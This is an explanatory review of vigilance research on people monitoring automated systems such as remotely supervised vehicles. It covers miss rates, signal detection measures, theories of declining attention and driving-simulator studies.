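# Missed alerts and declining vigilance when people monitor automated systems, and the effect of adding a control task

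## What does a person monitoring an automated system do, and how is a missed alert measured?

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to keep looking or listening for rare events for a long time. Many automated systems rely on it because somebody has to notice when the automation has failed or got stuck. A recent example is the work of remote operators, who monitor, assist or drive automated vehicles from a distance. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues, 2023) describes a control station, in use at the car-parts supplier Valeo, from which one person looks after four vehicles. A large overhead screen maps the vehicles' positions, and smaller screens below it show their battery charge, doors, network connection and live camera feeds. If one vehicle gets stuck, the operator turns to a curved monitor, a steering wheel and pedals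 to drive it, while someone still has to monitor the other three on the road.

As a monitoring period goes on, the operator may notice fewer problems or notice them more slowly. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. Steering one vehicle may also take attention away from the others, no matter how long the operator has been monitoring. Both effects lead to missed alerts, so they are easy to confuse.

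### From driving to supervising

In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the change in the operator's role as a shift from active to supervisory control. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, traces the same shift through air traffic control, nuclear power stations, factory inspection and the monitoring of patients' vital signs. Instruments now do much of the detecting, but a person still has to catch malfunctions and unusual events. Systematic study of vigilance began with British radar observers in the Second World War, whose lapses led to Norman Mackworth's laboratory experiments.

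A driver who stops paying attention soon notices the car drifting, but a supervisor who does the same usually gets no such warning, because most of the time nothing is wrong. In *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024) describe supervisors having too little to do while the vehicles run well and too much when one suddenly needs a person, and they expect either condition to make supervisors less reliable.

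What the person does from a distance varies a lot, and so do the terms for it. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) collected the terms that companies, researchers and legislators were using and found no common set. The most useful definitions are in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE. They depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment.

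In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps the driving task. When it can't manage a situation, it requests help, and a person supplies information or advice, such as a new route, a path around an obstacle, or permission to go ahead. In teleoperation, which the standard calls remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving task in real time over a video link. Grabbe and colleagues treat monitoring separately because the operator only observes, though he or she may start assisting or driving if needed. They add that these modes overlap in practice and that operators often move between them. They also expect remote driving to tie one operator to one vehicle, which is a problem if that operator was also supposed to be monitoring others.

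The distinction between continuous monitoring and answering requests matters when applying vigilance research to robotaxis. Waymo says its remote assistance agents answer specific requests from vehicles and do not continuously monitor any of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the agents as "overseeing" the robotaxis, which, combined with that ratio, could wrongly suggest that each agent watches 43 cars.

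Other companies set slightly different limits on what their staff can do. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, allows its staff to give advice but gives them no means of driving, its executive Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Tesla's letter to the same senator describes operators who watch a queue of help requests and, as a last resort, can take direct control of a vehicle that is stopped or nearly stopped and move it at up to 10 mph.

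An operator who waits for calls must still stay vigilant to notice them in the queue. This is much easier than the detection task at Valeo's station, because the vehicle has already detected the problem. But if the vehicle fails to detect that it is in difficulty, it sends no request, and an operator who only answers requests has no reason to check on it.

### Counting misses

In this research, an alert is any change on a display that the person monitoring it is supposed to notice and act on, with or without a sound. Experiments mix these changes with harmless ones, because someone who responded to every change would miss no alerts but would raise many false alarms. In Kalamkar and colleagues' task, participants had to say "battery" when a battery symbol dropped to one bar, but not when it changed to two bars.

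*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) sets out the four possible outcomes in the standard way. A hit is a response to an event that needs one, and a miss is a failure to respond to such an event. A false alarm is a response to a harmless event, and a correct rejection is leaving a harmless event alone. The miss rate is the share of alerts needing a response that got none within the time allowed, so it equals 100% minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of harmless events that drew a response.

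The miss rate depends partly on how long participants are given to respond. Kalamkar and colleagues showed each alert for 5 seconds and logged a miss if the participant had said nothing after 7. They added the two seconds so that someone who spotted an alert at the last moment, or fumbled for the right word, would still get credit. That is sensible, but a different limit could have produced a different miss rate from the same behaviour. If an operator answers four alerts after 2, 3, 4 and 6.5 seconds, the miss rate is zero with a 7-second limit and 25% with a 5-second limit.

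Outside the laboratory, the right time limit for a response depends on what happens if nobody answers. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) worked with a concept in which the vehicle stops itself safely before a person steps in, so no intervention is urgent. They measured how long people took to accept each request after it appeared, and treated the delay mainly as a matter of efficiency. If the vehicle were still moving towards something it hadn't recognised, the same delay could cause a crash.

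Reaction time, the interval from the start of an alert to the response, can be misleading. Researchers normally average it over detected alerts only, since a missed alert has no response to time. The four alerts in the earlier example average about 3.9 seconds. If the operator is just as quick on the three easy ones later in the shift but takes 8.5 seconds on the hard one, that response is past the limit and counts as a miss. The average over the remaining three then falls to 3.0 seconds, even though the operator has become slower on the hard alert. A flat or falling reaction time is therefore weak evidence that attention has held up, unless the miss rate also held steady.

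### Sensitivity and response criterion

A person can miss a signal because they fail to tell it from the background, or because they notice something but decide it isn't enough to report. The miss rate combines these two cases, which signal detection theory separates.

As Gawron explains the theory, every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. The amounts follow one bell curve for harmless events and a higher, overlapping one for real signals. The observer sets a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the person tells signals from harmless events. The response criterion is the position of the cut-off, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a signal.

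If both curves are normal with the same spread, hit and false-alarm rates are enough to calculate the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. When c is zero, the cut-off is halfway between the two curves, and a positive c means the observer is stricter.

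Suppose a monitor begins a watch with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, and hits later fall to 75%. Whether the drop reflects failing attention depends on the false alarm rate later in the watch, which many accounts leave out.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Later, false alarms down as well | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 |

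If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ drops from 2.93 to 2.32, and the monitor has become worse at telling signals from everything else. The value of c also rises, but only because the formula measures the cut-off from the halfway point between the curves, which shifts as they move together. The cut-off hasn't moved relative to the harmless events. If false alarms have fallen to about 1.2%, d′ is still 2.93, so the monitor can tell signals from everything else as well as before but needs stronger evidence before responding.

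This may happen in real data, because false alarms also tend to become less frequent during a watch. The National Academies' review concludes that the decrement often reflects a stricter criterion, and that true losses of sensitivity occur mostly in very demanding tasks.

Getting stricter may even be reasonable. Gawron gives the formula for the best cut-off, β, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be under "signal" than under "nothing there":

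β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities that an event is harmless or real, V(CR) and V(H) are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C(FA) and C(M) are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If one event in 20 is real and all the values and costs are equal, the best β is 19, a very demanding standard. A monitor who trained on frequent signals and then finds that they are rare is right to require stronger evidence, and will miss more signals as a result. If hits and misses together count for ten times as much as correct rejections and false alarms, the best β falls to 1.9. Better instructions or different incentives may therefore correct a poorly set criterion, but they will do little for a person who can no longer tell real events from harmless ones.

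These measures have practical limits. Kalamkar and colleagues presented 18 harmless alerts in each 15-minute condition, a normal number for a short experiment. Five per cent of 18 is about one false alarm, and 1.2% is about a fifth of one, so no individual's score could separate the lower two rows of the table. Their published error rate also combines false alarms with responses that used the wrong keyword, so d′ can't be calculated from the averages. Live video isn't divided into countable harmless events, so it has no false-alarm rate. The equal-spread bell curves are also an assumption, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent questioned as early as 1971.

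### Lower throughout, or a steeper decline

Adding a control task, meaning continuous manual work such as steering, can reduce detection in two different ways. The numbers here are invented and show the percentage of alerts detected in each quarter of a 40-minute watch.

| | 0–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–40 min | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 90 | 86 | 82 | 78 | 84 |
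| With control task: lower throughout | 75 | 71 | 67 | 63 | 69 |
| With control task: steeper decline | 90 | 76 | 62 | 48 | 69 |

In the "lower throughout" row, the control task lowers detection by 15 percentage points from the opening minutes, and this gap does not grow. Detection still falls by 12 points over the session because of time on task, meaning how long the person has been monitoring without a break. In the "steeper decline" row, the control task has no effect at first, and then detection falls by 42 points.

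The session averages are identical. A study that reports only the right-hand column would correctly show that the control task lowers detection by 15 points, but not which pattern produced the loss. Kalamkar and colleagues report only one average per condition in their comparison of monitoring with monitoring plus driving. Separating the patterns requires detection rates for successive periods, with and without the control task, and enough alerts in each period to make those rates reliable.

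The remedies also differ. If detection declines more steeply and rest restores it, relieving the operator every ten minutes would keep it near 90%. If detection is lower throughout, the same schedule would restore it only to 75%, and it would probably be better to avoid giving one person both jobs.

A monitoring task can look safe if it is judged only by how much detection declines over time, even when people miss signals throughout. The National Academies' review describes experiments from the 1960s in which Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, but the observers missed signals the whole time.

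Two declines that are equally steep in percentage points can differ in sensitivity (d′). Detection falls by 12 percentage points both in monitoring alone and in the "lower throughout" case. But if false alarms hold steady, the fall from 90% to 78% lowers d′ by about 0.51, while the fall from 75% to 63% lowers it by only about 0.34. Researchers can therefore find that a second task steepens the decline on one scale and not on the other.

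## How quickly does detection decline, and why?

### Mackworth's clock

Wartime radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay from the air for German submarines missed more of them as a patrol went on. The operators were highly trained and had an obvious motive to do well, according to the National Academies' review. Their lapses prompted Norman Mackworth's experiments. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an operator should stay on watch, so Mackworth turned the job into a simple laboratory task, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948.

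Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one equal step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than about one movement in a hundred was a skip.

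According to the National Academies' review, detection accuracy dropped by about 10 percent between the first and second half hours of a two-hour watch, then declined more gradually until the end.

Mackworth also found that detection recovered fully when observers took a 30-minute break after the first half hour. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting lowered their detection overall, but it rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, when they were to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their detection.

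The call may have improved detection by interrupting the task rather than by encouraging people. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, class it as an interruption, like the rest break, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Whatever the reason, people who had been missing signals for an hour could do much better almost at once, and any theory of the decline has to account for that.

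### A decline that can start within minutes

Detection usually declines too quickly for a half-hour watch to be safe. A 1974 analysis by Warren Teichner, cited in the National Academies' review, found that the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes. When Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, he found that detection declined from the first signal onward.

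Detection can decline within minutes, in jumping spiders as well as people. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from a 2019 experiment that compared the two over three periods of about four minutes each. The people's detection rate fell from about 80% to 70%, and the spiders' from about 57% to 40%. Shalev leaves open whether declines over minutes and declines over an hour are the same phenomenon, so a short experiment may not be a good guide to a long shift.

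The usual curve, steep at first and then flatter, is also an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that individuals rarely follow it closely, and that many studies publish only one average for the whole task. The starting level varies a lot too. Klein and Feltmate show curves from three laboratories whose tasks all had about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85% to about 75% in one, and from about 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

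### What makes it steeper

The strongest influence is probably the event rate, meaning how many events per minute the monitor has to check, including harmless ones. The National Academies' review reports that when events come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their detection usually declines more steeply. In several experiments, people did worse on a faster display even when researchers added enough signals to keep the probability that any event was a signal the same, so a lower proportion of signals can't fully explain the effect.

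The timing of events also affects detection. If an event arrives every two seconds, the observer can rest in between. When Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the timing irregular, observers had to watch continuously and did worse. Live video from a vehicle has no predictable gaps either.

Rare signals are harder to catch than frequent ones, but people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. Detection is also lower and less stable over time when signals are faint or brief. Making a signal last longer helps up to about four seconds. Kalamkar and colleagues showed their alerts for 5 seconds, so showing them for longer might have helped little, provided the participant was looking at the right screen.

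That proviso matters because people also do worse when they don't know where a signal will appear. They watch the places where signals are most likely and neglect the rest. Someone monitoring several vehicles might reasonably favour the one that has been causing trouble, and so be slow to notice a problem with another.

Memory is the most disputed influence. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is on the screen, as with a gauge that has its safe limit marked in red. In a successive task, the person monitoring has to compare each event with a remembered standard, as with the same gauge without the mark. Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman argued that successive tasks require more attention. In support of this, fast events, irregular timing and uncertain location all impair performance more in successive tasks.

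Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that part of the difference came from time limits. Their participants played air traffic controllers for 40 minutes, checking pairs of coloured letters for combinations that meant a collision. One group compared the two letters with each other, and the other compared them with a combination they had memorised. The researchers adjusted the display time for each person so that everyone started at a similar level. The two groups' declines differed only when the analysis imposed a deadline on responses. Both groups apparently slowed down over time, and slowing down causes more misses when an answer already takes longer. If so, relying on memory is most dangerous when an alert disappears quickly or needs a prompt response.

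Studies have found contradictory effects of adding more to watch. With Jerison's three displays, the decline came as early as the first signal, but Adams's observers, who had far more sources to watch, showed little or no decline. Practice may explain some of this difference. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. After that, performance held steady, and it declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention.

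### Less able to tell, or less willing to report?

Since 1963 psychologists have disagreed about whether detection falls because people lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter response criterion. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded from an experiment that observers became stricter, but Klein and Feltmate point out that the number of detections did not fall in that experiment. Also in 1963, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell when observers watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand. Sensitivity fell even when the observers had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which the criterion has no influence.

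In 1979, Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results by proposing that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the judgement depends on memory. To test this, he had people listen to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive task, they heard a repeated tone and listened for one slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which suggests that each group adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

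The pattern may be real even if memory doesn't cause it. Klein and Feltmate suggest that habituation, the brain's weakening response to a repeated stimulus, could also produce it. When the signal is a slightly louder tone, it closely resembles the tones before it, so a weaker response to them would also weaken the response to the signal. A tone inside a noise burst differs more from plain noise, so the response to it might not weaken.

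In a later, much larger analysis, Judi See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many without Parasuraman's combination of speed and memory load.

David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses could be an artefact of very low false-alarm rates. Suppose a monitor checks 200 harmless events in ten minutes with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the most likely count of false alarms is zero. The monitor then becomes stricter. Hits fall from 90% to 75% and the true false-alarm rate falls to about 0.01%, but the count is still zero. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, the researcher substitutes a small number, say half a false alarm in 200, for both periods. The calculated d′ drops from 4.09 to 3.48, although the monitor can tell signals from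 harmless events as well as before.

Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they replaced some of the other words with animals that don't have four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they analysed only the four-legged animals and these replacements, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Fernando Luna and colleagues (2021) later found a similar pattern in an attention test, where sensitivity seemed to fall only in participants whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero.

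Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues disputed the methods and reasoning of Thomson's team, and Klein and Feltmate agree that the team ignored large parts of the literature. The team's objection also can't easily explain Mackworth and Taylor's result, since most of the conditions in that study produced plenty of false alarms. The objection weakens evidence from easy tasks with few errors much more than evidence from difficult tasks.

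Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that the observer may have stopped looking. A daydreaming observer makes no hits and no false alarms, which in the averages can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) separated these possibilities by varying signal strength, because a lapse makes people miss even obvious signals, while a loss of sensitivity mostly affects difficult ones. McCarley and Yamani found lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same approach found only the lapses and the stricter criterion to be reliable.

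Two recent conference abstracts from the same laboratory also disagree. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of images and responded when one stayed up for 1,200 milliseconds instead of 800. Their sensitivity fell over time and their criterion rose. This happened whether targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, so modest changes in target frequency did not remove the decline.

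In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants instead had to call every image "short" or "long", so a missing response could be identified as a lapse and not mistaken for a decision that nothing was there. The criterion rose again, but this time sensitivity showed no significant change. Lapses also became more frequent over time, but this increase did not account for the shift in criterion.

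The improved method may explain the difference, but the 2026 images also lasted about twice as long. Events therefore came at roughly half the rate, which should reduce any loss of sensitivity. The estimated change in sensitivity was slightly negative, so a small loss is still possible.

The evidence is strong for a stricter criterion and growing for lapses. Loss of sensitivity probably occurs in fast or difficult tasks, but less widely than the 1995 analysis suggested.

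Ordinary learning may explain part of the shift to a stricter criterion. Angus Craig proposed in 1978 that people start out expecting too many signals, report more than there are, and then adjust until their reports match the real number. Results from 30 published studies fitted this well. An experienced operator who already knows how rare problems are would adjust less, so experiments on newcomers may overstate the decline.

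### Does attention run out or drift away?

Resource depletion, the oldest of the current explanations, holds that monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the supply recovers. This fits the finding that detection declines more steeply when events are fast, signals are faint or people have slept badly. It also fits physical signs of strain. The National Academies' review describes a three-hour experiment in which stress hormones rose during a quiet monitoring task, as they did during a deliberately overstimulating one.

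Some of the best-known evidence comes from *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), in which 64 students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, three dots flashed for a fifth of a second. In one flash out of 20, an outer dot was too far from the centre, which meant a damaged part. Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for every good part and did not press it for damaged ones, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. If attention simply drifts, the second group should have found the job less demanding.

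The two groups of monitors gave almost identical workload ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Both averages were near the upper end of the scale, far above those of people who had sorted playing cards. The monitors also reported more distress than the card sorters, and by the end they worried more about their performance. Detection declined in both groups, but less steeply in the group that pressed for good parts.

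These results make it hard to believe that the monitors were responding without thinking, but they are weaker evidence that monitoring used up a limited mental resource. The card sorting lasted 4 minutes and the monitoring 50, so some of the difference may be due to the time spent on each task. Staying focused on something boring can also feel like hard work. The monitors also reported less engagement with their task than the card sorters did, as one would expect if their attention had been drifting.

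Mackworth's telephone call is a bigger problem for the depletion account, because it is hard to see how a brief message could restore resources that an hour of watching had used up. Rewards can also briefly improve performance. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss one possible answer, that the brain keeps an energy reserve of glycogen and draws on it when a task seems worth the effort. They add that researchers have yet to show that glucose or glycogen plays a causal role in the decline. Without an independent measure of resources, the account risks inferring depletion from the same drop in performance it is supposed to explain.

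The underload account holds that people get bored because almost nothing happens, so they begin to respond by routine and their thoughts wander. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on and perform better when tasks are more engaging or varied. They also cite a study in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks to do. The account would explain the telephone result too, if the interruption made people more alert.

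Boredom alone doesn't explain why detection tends to fall more steeply when events come faster, since a display with 30 events a minute should be less boring than one with 5. A fast stream of identical events could plausibly be more boring because it is more repetitive, but this makes the boredom explanation harder to test unless researchers say beforehand which displays will count as boring.

Thomson and colleagues combined parts of both views in 2015. They assume that the total amount of attention stays constant, that the mind wanders by default, and that people gradually lose the control needed to keep their attention on the task. Performance declines sooner on a difficult task because the task leaves no attention to spare for daydreams. There is still little evidence for this explanation. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a small correlation between the decline in detection and the decline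 in control, and another study in which control didn't decline. It is also unclear why control would weaken.

According to the opportunity-cost account, people have a fixed amount of attention and keep weighing, mostly without noticing, what they gain by continuing against what they could be doing instead. After half an hour of watching with no gain, almost anything else seems more worthwhile. This fits the finding that rewards help only briefly. The wartime radar operators are harder to explain, because missing a submarine mattered enormously and they still missed more as the patrol went on. A supporter could say that any single minute of watching still felt low in value, but to test this, researchers would need to measure that value before they see the results.

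Another explanation is that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed this "malleable attentional resources theory" in 2002. In their driving simulator, as automation took over more of the driving, people gave fewer correct answers on a side task per second spent looking at it. They seemed to have less attention available, even though the driving required less. This could explain why a supervisor who has had nothing to do for an hour copes badly when something happens.

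Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study that provides some indirect support, in which detection declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. A later experiment did not reproduce this result. The main difficulty is distinguishing a smaller attentional capacity from one that is only partly used. Someone who has 60 units of attention and uses them all would perform like someone who has 100 and uses 60.

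### What each explanation predicts for a second task

The explanations lead to different expectations about how well people monitor when they must also steer a vehicle. Separating the opening minutes from the later decline makes these expectations easier to compare.

| Explanation | Detection in the first minutes | Decline as the watch goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Lower if the two tasks together need more attention than is available | Steeper, because attention runs out faster |
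| Underload and mind-wandering | Similar, or slightly better | Shallower, if the second task keeps the person engaged |
| Opportunity cost | Lower if steering seems more worthwhile than watching | Steeper if steering keeps seeming more worthwhile; shallower if alerts carry a real reward |
| Shrinking capacity | Little change at first, because capacity has not yet shrunk | Shallower with a light second task; detection stays low if the combined load is too heavy |

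Low detection in the first minutes would be little help in deciding which explanation is right, because a person looking at the road ahead can't read a battery symbol on another screen, even when their attention is fresh. The change in slope is more informative because resource depletion and underload predict opposite changes.

Even a steeper decline would not prove depletion. Thomson and colleagues' account also implies a steeper decline, since a monitor who is steering has no spare attention and any daydreaming takes attention the task needs. The opportunity-cost account allows a steeper decline too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the rewards while keeping the amount of work the same. If paying people more for detecting alerts restored detection late in the watch, it would be difficult to argue that their attention had run out.

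Waiting for a call lowered overall detection in Mackworth's telephone group. This is an early hint of how adding a control task might affect detection, but waiting involves no manual work, and the result is only an overall figure.

### Does the laboratory create the problem?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is partly "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by the treatment itself. Hemmerich and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that attention declines because people are made to monitor something they didn't choose to watch. Experimenters have volunteers watch a dull display, forbid them to do anything else, and then treat their declining attention as a general human trait. Outside the laboratory, people can often set their own pace, look around or take a break.

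Missing a signal in a laboratory task, such as a skipped step, also has almost no consequences, whereas missing a tumour can lead to a death. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline over time, which is some support for Hancock. But mammogram readers differ from vehicle monitors in more than motivation, because they examine a new image each time, while a monitor may look at the same uneventful screen for an hour.

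The usual reply is that automation turns operators into supervisors, who must keep the same kind of watch. Grier and colleagues note that signals normally make up 2% to 5% of events in the laboratory and may be rarer still at work, which would make the real job harder in that respect. Hemmerich and colleagues point to declines during automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The National Academies' review describes a realistic test in which soldiers became slower to detect enemy silhouettes during three hours of simulated sentry duty. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

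This reply answers the claim that the decline is only a product of the laboratory. It doesn't refute Hancock's explanation of the cause, and may even strengthen it, because someone has chosen to give the operator a dull display and nothing else to do. A company could instead spare its staff continuous monitoring by having its vehicles request help, as Waymo does, but a vehicle in trouble might fail to request it.

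## Does the decline appear when people supervise vehicles and aircraft?

People who supervise a simulated automated car miss more hazards as the drive goes on. The evidence from aircraft is patchier. The decline probably occurs in working life too, but it is hard to separate there from tiredness and distraction.

### Forty minutes in a car that drives itself

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed on suitable roads, but the person in the driver's seat still has to watch for anything the car can't handle, and the car may give no warning when it fails. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Texas Tech University tested how well people sustain this monitoring. Over a 40-minute simulated drive, participants detected fewer hazards as time went on and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found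 the monitoring demanding and stressful.

Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. If that is a relative figure, a driver who detected 80 of every 100 hazards at the beginning would have detected 56 at the end. False alarms stayed level, which suggests that drivers became less sensitive to hazards and did not just apply a stricter criterion for reporting them.

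A follow-up experiment used nearly the same procedure with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was just under 20. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. Other cars waited at intersections, and the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever one stuck out 38 cm into the lane. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, and roughly one in 19 stuck out that far. The researchers took away phones and watches beforehand and didn't tell the drivers how long the drive would last.

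The drivers were split into four groups of 15. Half of the drivers passed 15 waiting cars a minute and the other half passed 30. Within each half, some drivers knew that the cars would alternate between left and right, while for others the side was random.

Detection fell significantly between the first ten minutes and the second, with no significant change after that. Laboratory declines usually have the same shape.

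This time false alarms also fell, perhaps because 10% of the cars in the practice drive were dangerous. Once drivers noticed that danger was rarer after practice, they had good reason to become stricter about calling a car dangerous. But their sensitivity also fell, which a stricter criterion can't explain.

The fall in sensitivity was small, and the researchers' calculations could have overstated or understated it. They replaced false-alarm rates of zero, about 11% of the total, with 0.2%, which can make drivers look less sensitive than they were. They also replaced perfect detection rates, about 14% of the total, with roughly 97%. If most perfect scores came early in the drive, this would have hidden some of the decline. The false-alarm rate stayed level in the 2018 experiment, which is probably better evidence that drivers lose sensitivity.

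Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came faster or when the side was unpredictable. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest, but the differences in decline between conditions were not statistically significant. Drivers in the slower conditions met only eight dangerous cars in each ten-minute period, so each miss lowered their score for that period by 12.5 percentage points. A real difference could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

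The researchers took their results as support for resource depletion. The harder monitoring task did lower detection overall, but almost any theory would predict that, because a car that might appear on either side is harder to spot from the first minute. Drivers' workload ratings also didn't differ significantly between the conditions. That is worrying in its own right, because it suggests that people may not notice when monitoring has become too difficult for them.

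### Why other driving studies look different

McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on partially automated driving and attributed the decline to drivers having too little to do. Drivers often rate automated driving as less demanding than manual driving on the NASA-TLX workload scale, which seems to support this explanation, but the drivers who watched for badly parked cars gave ratings well above the middle of the scale.

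These drivers had very different jobs, though both count as supervising an automated car. In 40 minutes at 60 mph, the drivers in the follow-up experiment covered 40 miles, passed 600 or 1,200 waiting cars and met 32 or 64 dangerous ones. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a more highly automated vehicle on real roads, which needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At that rate, most 40-mile trips would contain no hazard that required the driver. The parked-car task is closer to inspecting parts on a fast production line than to an ordinary motorway journey, so it isn't surprising that people found it hard work.

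The studies in the review also had mixed results on whether drivers' responses slow down during an automated drive. The results seem to depend on what drivers had to respond to.

| What drivers responded to | Change in response time during automated driving |
|---|---|
| Emergencies, such as an obstacle the car failed to detect | Usually slower |
| A vibration, on a real highway | Slower in the second half |
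| One of two kinds of signal, such as a high or low tone | No consistent slowing |
| A particular billboard | Slower, but not significantly |
| Red cars | No significant change |

One possible explanation is that a frequent signal gives a bored driver something to do. As McWilliams and Ward point out, a detection task meant to measure the decline could then help to prevent it. Another is that billboards and red cars probably stay in view much longer than a third of a second, so a driver whose attention drifts briefly can still notice them. Response times also normally exclude missed signals, so a driver could miss more of the red cars and still show no change in response time.

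Emergencies are more realistic, but researchers can't include many of them without keeping drivers on edge. In nine of the 20 papers, drivers faced only one critical event per drive. With this design, researchers can compare people who have driven for 10 minutes with others who have driven for 30, but they can't track how one person's detection changes. An experiment with two critical events per drive and 30 participants found no significant difference between automated and manual driving, which is weak evidence for or against a difference.

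There is better evidence that automation makes the decline worse. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with the automation on (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*). They measured response times on a detection task over eight periods and found that responses slowed more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to the design of the car's interface. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) also found a worse decline with automation (*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*).

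Steering therefore seems to help people stay alert to the road, and some driving might also help a remote operator monitor better. But a driver who steers is looking at the same road on which the hazards appear, while an operator steering one of four vehicles has to look away from the other three. Comparing manual and automated driving can't show whether being more alert would make up for looking away.

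It is also uncertain how much laboratory research on vigilance applies to driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, compiled 18 features of classic vigilance tasks, such as rare signals, frequent harmless events and a long duration. They checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving for these features. Tasks that were part of normal driving had only 36% of the features on average, compared with 64% for extra tasks, such as pressing a button at a tone.

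The low figure for normal driving, 36%, is partly due to poor reporting. The publications didn't specify whether another 46% of the features were present, so only about 18% were clearly absent. Only 21% of the normal driving tasks had a stated signal rate, even though signal rates strongly affect detection. The true figure could therefore be much higher than 36%, but the published descriptions don't include enough detail to tell.

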